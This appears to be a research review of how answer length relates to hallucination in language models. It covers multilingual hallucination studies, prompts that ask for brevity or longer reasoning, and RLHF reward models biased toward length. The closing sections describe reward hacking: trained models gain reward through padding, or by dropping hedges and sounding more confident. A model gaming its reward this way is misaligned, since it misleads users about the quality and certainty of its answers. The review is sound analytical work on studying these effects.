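Recall is also hard to measure. GPT-4 wrote passages and inserted errors into them, and the researchers checked how many of these errors the detector found. For five languages, people marked the errors as well. Using their labels instead of GPT-4's lowered the German estimates by about a quarter and raised the Turkish ones by about 12%. The two sets of estimates have a correlation of 0.83, which the researchers take as support for using GPT-4's labels in the other languages. But some correlation is automatic because both sets start from the same detector counts. Also, no one checked the Hebrew or Sindhi labels.

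### Weaker languages, shorter answers

The models wrote longer answers in the languages they knew better, the opposite of what we would expect if they padded their answers when they knew less. The longer answers contained more hallucinated tokens simply because they were longer.

The rate itself was unrelated to length across languages (a correlation of −0.05) and to how much text a language has on the web or in Wikipedia. If models filled gaps in their knowledge with invented detail, the rate should have been higher in languages like Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles.

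This is good evidence against the idea that models generally write more where they know less. It is weaker evidence about the rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to 0.32 if each language counts as one data point, and errors in the detector's correction would make a real correlation harder to see. The comparison is between languages, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that GPT-4o made more errors per claim when asked for longer English biographies.

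Length did matter in combination with model size. Ul Islam and colleagues compared small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) with large ones (7 to 9 billion). The large models hallucinated less overall, and the gap widened as answers got longer (an interaction of −1.02, *p* = 0.001). Extra length was therefore a worse sign in a small model than in a large one, and pooling the two groups could hide opposite trends. They also found that models supporting more languages hallucinated more (a correlation of 0.88), but the reported *p*-value of 0.049 implies only five data points.

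### Short answers can still be padded

A per-token hallucination rate can't detect harmless padding. If a 100-token answer has 10 hallucinated tokens and the model adds 100 tokens of harmless repetition, the rate falls from 10% to 5%. The researchers read 60 German and Arabic answers from one model, Aya-23-8B, and found repeated words or sentences in 10% of them.

Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, measured length and padding separately. They gave two Llama 3.1 models 54 school-level questions in 12 languages and translated the answers into English before measuring their length. The larger model's answers were shorter in languages with fewer speakers, with a correlation of 0.42 between number of speakers and answer length. The smaller model's answers were short in every language.

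Bilingual raters scored some of the answers for unnecessary content, from 1 (none) to 5 (most of the answer), and for incorrectness, from 1 (nothing wrong) to 3 (clearly wrong):

| Language | Unnecessary content, 8B model | Unnecessary content, 70B model | Incorrectness, 8B model | Incorrectness, 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Hindi | 2.13 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
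| Hebrew | 3.48 | 2.11 | 1.93 | 1.44 |

Both models gave worse answers in Hebrew, with more irrelevant material, even though the larger one tended to write less in languages with few speakers. Verbosity in the strict sense may therefore rise in a language the model handles poorly, while length falls. The study is small, and the raters scored only four languages. In one of them, Farsi, the larger model did about as well as in English.

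### Words, tokens and habits

How answer lengths compare across languages depends on the unit. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 68 questions in English and Norwegian. The Norwegian answers had 20% fewer words (345 against 428) but 31% more tokens (804 against 614), because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks Norwegian words into more pieces. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which tests a Greek reasoning model, argues that words are the fairer unit.

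Token counts usually overstate length in weaker languages, yet the answers in those languages were still shorter, which strengthens the thirty-language result in one respect. However, the models had to stop at 1,024 tokens, and that limit allows fewer words in languages whose words take more tokens.

Answer length also depends on factors other than a model's knowledge. When Nguyen and colleagues asked models to answer in English instead of Norwegian, the average answer fell from 345 words to 204, although the models' knowledge had not changed.

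Some models write more in languages in which they are weaker. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Aya-Vision-8B's answers in six Indian languages were 2.5 to 4 times as long as its English ones, measured in characters. The cause is unknown. GPT-4o and three other models wrote about the same amount in those languages as in English, or less.

Reasoning traces may behave differently from answers. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which compares a GPT and a Claude model across 43 languages, the GPT model used the most extra output tokens in Icelandic (a factor of 1.51). Accuracy also tended to be lower in languages that took more tokens. Tokenization must account for some of this, but models may also need more written steps in a weak language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that reasoning models had more trouble in Swahili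 than in English or Chinese when their traces were cut short.

### Why does Icelandic look so much worse?

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, contradict the claim that hallucination rates are unrelated to a language's resources. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, has training data for 215 languages, and they used it to compare five models in four. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

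| Language | Tokens flagged, Qwen3-0.6B | Answers flagged, Qwen3-0.6B | Tokens flagged, Cogito-Llama-70B | Answers flagged, Cogito-Llama-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 15% | 19% |

An answer counts as flagged if it contains at least one flagged token. The order of the languages was the same for all five models under both measures, so neither the unit nor model size explains the conflict. The two studies differ in other ways:

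| | Study of 30 languages | Study of four languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Answer an open question from memory | Find a short answer in a supplied article |
| Questions | From each language's own Wikipedia | From each language's own Wikipedia |
| Detector | One for all languages, trained on machine-translated examples | One per language, trained on false answers by GPT-5-mini |
| Correction for detector errors | Yes | No |

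German is the only language in both. Ul Islam and colleagues also had to leave out some of the languages where models are weakest, including Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, because GPT-4 couldn't write them well enough to create test data. Leaving them out makes a link with resources harder to find.

False alarms could explain some of the Icelandic result. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detectors may overestimate hallucination in languages with poorer training data, and that splitting words into more tokens could inflate the rate. Extra tokens need not change the share of tokens flagged, since they add to both the flagged count and the total. But each one gives the detector another chance to flag the answer by mistake. Detector quality is a less convincing explanation for Danish. The Danish and German detectors had almost the same accuracy on test data (about 90%), yet the smallest model's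 share of flagged answers was three times as high in Danish as in German.

The task probably matters more. A model answering an open question can choose what to mention and when to stop, so a model that knows little can give a short answer instead of a false one. In reading comprehension, the question determines which fact the model must give, and a model that misreads the Icelandic article will get it wrong.

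### The same facts in different languages

Studies that ask the same questions in each language usually find worse answers in the languages where models are weak. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, translated thousands of simple factual questions into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered "Mertzon" in English and German, but answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali. Its accuracy on capitals was 86% in English, 74% in German, 37% in Bengali and 31% in Urdu.

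Grading errors can't account for a drop that large, since the automatic grader agreed with people on more than 88% of the non-English answers checked. The pattern extends beyond one-word replies to open-ended answers. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a language-model judge rated such answers lower in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

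The lack of any such pattern in the thirty-language study may therefore come from its questions. The Sindhi questions were about subjects in the Sindhi Wikipedia, and the Hebrew ones were about subjects in the Hebrew Wikipedia. If a small Wikipedia has a larger share of well-known subjects, its questions will be easier, which could offset the models' weaker grasp of the language. Asking the models the same questions in every language would test this.

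### Detectors trained on translations

Detectors can work in languages where the model does badly. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers on four models' internal activity. With training data in the same language, the average AUROC for questions about capitals was 0.79 in English and about 0.74 in Bengali, while the models' accuracy dropped much more. But a similar classifier trained only on English had an AUROC below 0.6 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

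The detector in the thirty-language study had training data in every language, but the data was machine-translated from English. Translation can change the facts a detector is supposed to learn from. Some systems that Datta and colleagues tried turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A true sentence mistranslated this way would still be labelled "true". General-purpose models have similar trouble as detectors. In *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested were best at spotting hallucinations in English and worst in Hindi.

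### The newest models

Models have become much better at answering exam questions in languages where they were weak. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice exams, as a percentage of each model's English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. An earlier version of *Multilingual support* listed 78.9% as the best Yoruba score, on a different translation of the exams. These scores don't measure how well the models write in Yoruba or whether their longer answers are true.

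Knowledge about a place can be missing even when a model handles its languages well. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked eight models 100 questions about official statistics, such as fertility rates. Native speakers wrote the questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The researchers also asked matching questions about the UK and the US:

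| Language of the question | UK | US | Nigeria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| Yoruba | 28% | 27% | 11% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their accuracy on the UK and US questions when asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. Yet no model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language. For the strongest models, the subject therefore reduced accuracy much more than the language did.

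The sample is narrow, since 81 of the Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. The prompt also limited models to the answer alone, so the study can't show whether they pad their answers when they lack a Nigerian statistic.

### Confident wording in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether assertive wording is a better guide to whether an answer is correct in some languages than in others. The researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to express certainty or doubt. Annotators classified the wording of GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those labels classified the Llama models' answers.

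The researchers define overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o it was 11% in English and 15% to 18% in the other languages. Comparing these figures with the error rate for all answers shows whether strong wording is a warning sign:

| Language | GPT-4o, all answers wrong | GPT-4o, strong answers wrong | Llama 8B, all answers wrong | Llama 8B, strong answers wrong |
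| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 19% | 11% | 41% | 38% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 63% | 63% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 77% | 77% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 69% | 70% |

In all four languages, strong wording from GPT-4o was a modest sign that an answer was correct. From the smaller Llama model, it was almost no guide to correctness outside English. The German result is suspicious, though, because random guessing among four options would produce fewer errors, at 75%. The researchers also analyzed the wording of only the 29% of GPT-4o's English answers that expressed a level of certainty.

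The models' wording followed each language's conventions. In Mandarin, 80% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were strong, compared with 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% were weak. A Japanese "I think" is therefore weaker evidence of doubt than an English one, and readers seem to treat it that way.

The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions in both of their languages, with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English.

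Rathi and colleagues multiply reliance by overconfidence to get overreliance risk, the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader uses it anyway. For GPT-4o it was 7.5% in English (0.66 × 0.11) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.79 × 0.15). The calculation combines results from exam questions and geography trivia, and it assumes that readers are as likely to use a wrong answer as a right one. It also leaves out how often a model uses strong wording, and GPT-4o used it less often in Japanese than in German or Mandarin.

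These languages all have plenty of training data, and the models are from 2024. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) covers newer models and 20 languages, using 309,815 real conversations about subjective questions. After controlling for task and topic, it found that Claude leaned towards depth in English and brevity in Arabic. In Dutch, Claude was most open about its own uncertainty and errors, and in Indonesian it was most inclined to give a polished, confident answer. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the Indonesian answers may be no less reliable than the Dutch ones.

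## Telling models to be brief or to reason longer

When long answers are often wrong, asking for shorter ones helps only if the length or the added content causes the errors. If hard questions cause both the length and the errors, a shorter answer to the same question will be wrong just as often, and the reader will have lost a warning sign. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from correlations alone, but they can by asking the same question with different instructions about length.

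An experiment that tells a model to be brief or to reason longer measures the effect of that instruction, which may change more than the word count. A request for brevity can remove a repeated sentence or a shaky detail, but it can also remove the reasoning that leads to the answer or a warning that the question makes no sense. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, requests for shorter biographies seem mostly to have removed less reliable facts, so a larger share of the claims was true. In other experiments, the instructions removed other things, so the results differ.

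### Brief answers to satirical questions

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found that asking for brevity made many models more likely to repeat false stories. The researchers work for Giskard, a Paris company that sells AI testing and so benefits when tests reveal problems. Giskard has published the code and a set of the questions, so others can check the result.

The researchers took the false stories from satirical websites and ironic forum posts in English, French and Spanish, and turned them into serious-sounding questions. One question was which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the paper's example of a failure, the model replies that Italy will send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan.

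Each of 17 models gave about 430 answers under neutral instructions and 446 under instructions to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words". The totals differ, so the two conditions can't have used every question equally often, which slightly weakens the comparison. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. When a question assumed something false, a model passed if it said it knew of no such event. When the question assumed nothing false and only the satirical answer was false, any other answer passed, even a wrong one. The test therefore measures resistance to false stories, not general accuracy.

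Eleven of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, may have had drops too small for the test to detect. With this many answers, a model that passes 70% of the time would have to drop by about 6 points for the difference to be significant.

Giskard argues that a brief answer leaves no room to correct a false premise. GovTech's *Do requests for short answers make AI chatbots hallucinate more?* quotes the team as writing that "models consistently choose brevity over accuracy" when forced to keep it short. "Consistently" is too strong for a result that was significant in 11 of 17 models. Nor can the lack of room be literal, because the four-word answer "No such plan exists" would pass. More likely, a request for a few words steers the model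 towards the expected kind of answer, in this case the name of a country. The experiment can't test either explanation, because it varied only the request for brevity.

### A word limit that seemed to help

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the opposite result, a large gain from brevity. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and picked out the 115 on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better than large ones (70 billion or more). Three small and four larger models then answered those 115 problems with three prompts. The brevity prompt limited mathematics solutions to 50 words and reading-comprehension answers to 10. For multiple-choice questions, which made up 68 of the 115 problems, it asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation.

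| Prompt | Larger models correct | Small models correct | Median length, larger models (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% | 197 |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 78 |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 57 |

Hakim concludes that larger models make errors because they write too much, but the choice of problems makes this doubtful. Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly and small ones well with the ordinary prompt, and some of those results must have been accidents of that prompt. Almost any new prompt would then tend to raise the larger models' scores and lower the small models', and both alternatives did. Hakim didn't try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems. If it lowered the larger models' scores there by just 2.2 points, that would cancel their whole gain.

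The brief prompt also asked for an option letter, while the ordinary multiple-choice prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". The grading program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so part of the gain may come from the program finding one in more replies. Hakim checked 200 replies by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly, but that check could have missed a problem concentrated in these 115 questions.

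The reading comprehension results support this suspicion. This was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the "brief" prompt didn't narrow the gap between small and larger models (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). But the ordinary prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the "brief" prompt asked for yes or no "and why", so the comparison didn't test brevity. It therefore can't support Hakim's suggestion that the models needed to elaborate in order to combine sentences from the passage.

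The mathematics results are better evidence for Hakim's conclusion because the answer is a number whatever the prompt. The small models' 13.1-point lead became a 7.7-point lead for the larger models, though this result comes from only 13 problems.

Comparing the brief prompt with the answer-only prompt is a fairer test of length, because both specify a format. The brief prompt, which left room for some working or a reason, did better by 4.8 points for the larger models and 11.8 points for the small ones. This comparison is still imperfect, because the larger models wrote a median of 57 tokens even when told to give only the answer. Zhang and colleagues' models similarly often exceeded a three-word limit.

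### Pushing a model past its stopping point

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened the reasoning instead. They repeatedly replaced the marker that ends a model's reasoning trace with the word "Wait" and let the model continue. They tested this on three sets of mathematics problems, using three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

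As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose at first and then fell. On grade-school problems, the smallest model averaged 385 tokens of reasoning by default and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens but dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000. On the harder MATH-500 problems, where it averaged 2,657 tokens by default, accuracy rose from 83.2% to about 84.7%, then fell to 78.3%.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gain is an illusion. In their model, a bell curve describes the answers that the language model might give, and another describes the score for each answer. If *d* is the distance between the centres of the two curves and *v* is the sum of their variances, the expected score is

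exp(−*d*² / 2*v*) / √(2π*v*),

which is highest when *v* = *d*². If the typical answer is far from the best one, spreading the answers out brings some of them closer to it, until they are too spread out. If the typical answer is already the best one (*d* = 0), any extra spread lowers the score. The researchers did find that answers varied more as the traces grew. On the grade-school problems, the entropy of the final answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by about 6,100 tokens.

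This explains the fall better than the rise. A mathematics answer gets no credit for being close, and random variation seldom produces the right number. Yet the first extra reasoning cut the smallest model's error rate on the grade-school problems by more than a quarter (5.1 points out of 17.8). It seems more likely that some of the rechecking found real mistakes.

The decline also doesn't show that length makes a naturally long trace wrong. At 16,000 tokens, the model had written about 40 times as much as it would have by itself, and its training probably never covered that situation. The extra computation wasn't harmful in itself either. When Ghosal and colleagues spent the same 16,000 tokens on many separate attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by about 10% instead of falling by about 12%. They didn't test models larger than 8 billion parameters.

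### Reasoning about questions with no settled answer

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, predicted that reasoning would do harm when a model can't tell how reliable its own evidence is. Bogdan preregistered the hypothesis and the analysis. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 31 questions that Bogdan considers impossible to settle, such as long-range forecasts and questions about invented things. They also answered 14 control questions about multiplication and probability. Bogdan prompted them to answer directly or to reason in up to 3 steps, about 7, about 15, or any number of steps. Five repetitions of each combination produced 7,875 answers.

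On the uncertain questions, the prompt listed "cannot be determined" as an option, and only that answer counted as correct. Models chose it 77.1% of the time when answering directly and an average of 64.4% of the time when told to reason. After allowing for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimates the drop at 17.3 points, with a 95% credible interval of 7.7 to 25.5. On the control questions, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

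Most of the damage came from the first three reasoning steps, which lowered scores by 10.6 points. Going from 3 steps to 15 lowered them by another 2.1. The effect differed greatly by model. It was clear in the three Qwen2.5 models, one of which lost nearly 40 points. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to do worse, but neither result was conclusive alone. Mistral-7B showed no clear effect, and in Phi-3.5, the smallest model, the effect was reversed. A stricter analysis that let the effect vary by question lowered the probability of a harmful effect to 93.5%, just under the 95% threshold Bogdan had set for the main analysis.

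A model can answer "cannot be determined" less often without its answers getting worse. One forecasting question in Bogdan's pool asks whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030, and a forecaster could reasonably answer "no". Another question defines an invented kind of sequence, a "fnobel", by the rule that each term satisfies *a*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *a*ₖ(1 + 1/*k*), and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, … is one "of order 1". The definition never says what the order means, but the whole sequence obeys the rule, so "yes" is at least defensible, whereas Bogdan's pilot study treated "cannot be determined" as the right answer.

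The controls can't settle this because they all have definite answers. If reasoning only makes models more likely to commit to an answer, it would lower scores on the uncertain questions but not affect multiplication scores. Answerable questions with "cannot be determined" among the options would be a better control, since a model could then lose points by abstaining too often.

Bogdan's data also show that the length models choose for themselves can be misleading. When the analysis used the number of steps models wrote instead of the instruction they received, extra steps appeared to help on the uncertain questions relative to the controls. The interaction between length and question type changed from −0.69 to +0.42, but counting paragraphs instead of sentences made it negative again. Models choose how much to write partly in response to how an attempt is going, so a link between step count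 and accuracy may not reflect the effect of the extra steps. The same problem affects the long traces that precede wrong answers in reasoning models. The correlation may be a useful warning, but it doesn't show that a shorter trace would have been right.

### What the missing words were doing

Whether cutting words helps depends largely on whether they come before or after the answer. A language model writes in order, so text after the answer cannot have helped produce it. Removing a restatement there does no harm, and removing extra facts can avoid errors, as it seems to have done in the biographies.

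A model may need some of the working it writes before its answer. Hakim's answer-only prompt and the early gains from "Wait" both suggest that some working helps, and the later losses show that there can be too much. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work by Wu and others that also found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates overthinking that only wastes words from overthinking that makes answers worse, and notes that models sometimes reach a correct solution and then revise it into a wrong one. Accuracy improves only when the harmful kind is cut, though cutting the other kind still saves time.

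*Phare* and Bogdan's study disagree most sharply. Both tested whether models would decline to give a straight answer to a question that doesn't have one. Brevity made models less likely to decline in *Phare* and more likely to decline in Bogdan's study. The models and questions differed, and Bogdan compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning, not with ordinary replies. But the most important difference may be that Bogdan's prompt offered "cannot be determined" as an option, so models could decline in three words, whereas *Phare*'s models had to come up with an objection themselves. If that explains the disagreement, adding "or say that the question is mistaken" to *Phare*'s brief prompts, which neither study tried, should remove much of the harm.

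Neither study included reasoning models, which can work through a problem in the trace and then answer in a sentence. Limiting the length of the final answer should reduce their accuracy in mathematics less than it does for other models. But it could still keep a correction out of the final answer, which is the only part the user reads.

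## Reward models that score longer answers higher

An instruction to be brief affects one reply, but a model's default answer length depends on its training, and RLHF often makes answers longer.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate example answers. The developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, each labeled to show which answer is better. The labels may come from annotators, users' votes or another language model. The reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. The developers train it to give the better answer in each pair the higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

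Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula to connect scores with preferences. If two answers have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the first is the preferred one is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))).

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, and equal scores give 50%. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to an answer's score for every token, whatever the token contributes. If someone pads an answer with 300 tokens that don't improve its content, its score rises by 0.6, and the predicted preference for it over the original is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%.

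Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight bias. A common algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. If training ran to completion, each answer's probability would be proportional to its starting probability times exp(*R*/λ), where *R* is the answer's reward. If two answers are equally likely at the start, but one has 100 tokens of padding that add 0.2 to its reward, the reward model prefers the padded answer with a probability of only 55%. With λ = 0.04, however, training to completion would make the padded answer exp(0.2/0.04) ≈ 148 times as likely as the other. Real training stops well short of that limit, but it still tends to make the padded answer more likely.

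### Reward gains that came from length

Researchers had long noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. WebGPT has general questions with long answers and human labels. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, using prompts designed to make one more helpful than the other.

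To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and, within each band, compared rewards before and after training. They also trained models with a reward based on length alone, 1 − |*n*/*L* − 1|, where *n* is the answer's length and *L* is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
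| Mean length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is rough, because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty the figure was 15%, which is still small. Stack is the exception, with more than half of its gain unrelated to length. Its answers were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

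The length-only reward produced nearly the same win rates as the learned one. The judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model lengthens its answers with description instead. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

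These win rates come from OpenAI models that simulate human annotators and may have a length bias of their own. The study also didn't check whether the answers were true. It is good evidence that rewards can rise without much improvement in content, but it doesn't show whether the added text contained more errors.

### Why the bias was hard to remove

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer matches the human labels 55.7% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

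Singhal and colleagues traced the preference for longer answers to how reward models learn. For most pairs of answers, the two scores stayed close together throughout training, which suggests that the model learned little from those pairs. When the model clearly favoured one answer, that answer was usually the longer one, whether it was the better or the worse of the two.

Changing the reinforcement learning stage didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, discarding long outputs and rescaling the rewards. Most successful runs produced shorter answers than ordinary RLHF, but the answers were always longer than before RLHF, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary RLHF. Penalising length or discarding long outputs often kept the reward from rising at all.

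Changes to the reward model's training data were more successful. One method balanced the data so that the better answer was shorter as often as it was longer. Another added pairs in which an answer to the question was labeled better than an answer to a different question.

| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy | WebGPT: length correlation | Stack: accuracy | Stack: length correlation | RLCD: accuracy | RLCD: length correlation |
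| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| With off-topic answers | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80.0% | 0.43 |

No method worked in all three settings. Balancing worked best on Stack, where a language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF (148 tokens against 203), and its answers beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing left most of the length correlation in place and produced worse answers. Adding off-topic answers preserved accuracy everywhere, but on RLCD the trained model wrote longer answers than with ordinary RLHF (112 tokens against 94).

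### Newer reward models can penalise length

Reward hacking is when a model gains reward without doing its task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, its most common form. But newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a padded rewrite of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should score the concise and padded versions above the wrong solution equally often.

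| Reward model | Concise correct solution scored above wrong one | Padded correct solution scored above wrong one | Padded, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and it scored 83.7% only because the correct solution was longer. The four newer models favor shorter answers, probably because their developers chose training data to remove the preference for length and overcorrected. When a correct solution was padded, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred it to a wrong one only slightly more than half the time.

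The correction in the last column changes the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues average the activations for padded correct solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to a unit vector **p**. For any new answer with activations **h**, they compute the reward from **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**, which has no component in the direction of **p**. This removes information about length whether the reward model favoured longer answers or penalised them.

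On RewardBench 2, a broad test set for reward models, the correction moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation between length and reward further from zero, from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues interpret this as undoing some of the penalty on long answers. That is plausible, because a correlation across many different prompts is a poor measure of bias. If answers to prompts that call for length also tend to get high scores, the correlation will be positive even if extra length never helps. Among answers to the same general chat prompts, AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation was slightly negative (−0.061), and a version of the correction fitted to such prompts brought it close to zero (−0.011). However, the corrected model's choices won only 46.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with its original ones. For the other four reward models, the correction improved the choices.

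All five reward models also penalised hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the rate at which it outscored a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 points. Training a language model on such scores encourages it to drop its hedges, whether or not its answers are correct.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

Some developers subtract a charge for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They repeated each condition four times and measured accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the trivia set TriviaQA:

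| Charge per token | Mean length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence on TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% |
| None | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 0.04 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 0.08 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

Without a length penalty, RLHF made answers only 6% longer, though a 256-token cap during training limited their growth. With the larger penalty, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Trivia answers take only a few words, so lack of space is an unlikely cause. The model's stated confidence also predicted correctness less well, with its AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

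Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When length no longer raises the score, training reinforces other features that do, in this case confidence. Dropping hedges shortens an answer and also raises its score if the reward model penalises them. The researchers didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence, and the rise in confidence was small. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a length penalty can do damage than that it shifts training pressure to confident wording. It also covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the 41% accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

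The usual tests of a correction can miss such damage because they score a fixed set of answers, whereas training changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and therefore the same test scores, but different starting language models. Training with the corrected reward gives truly better answers than training with the uncorrected one in two cases, and worse answers in the other two.

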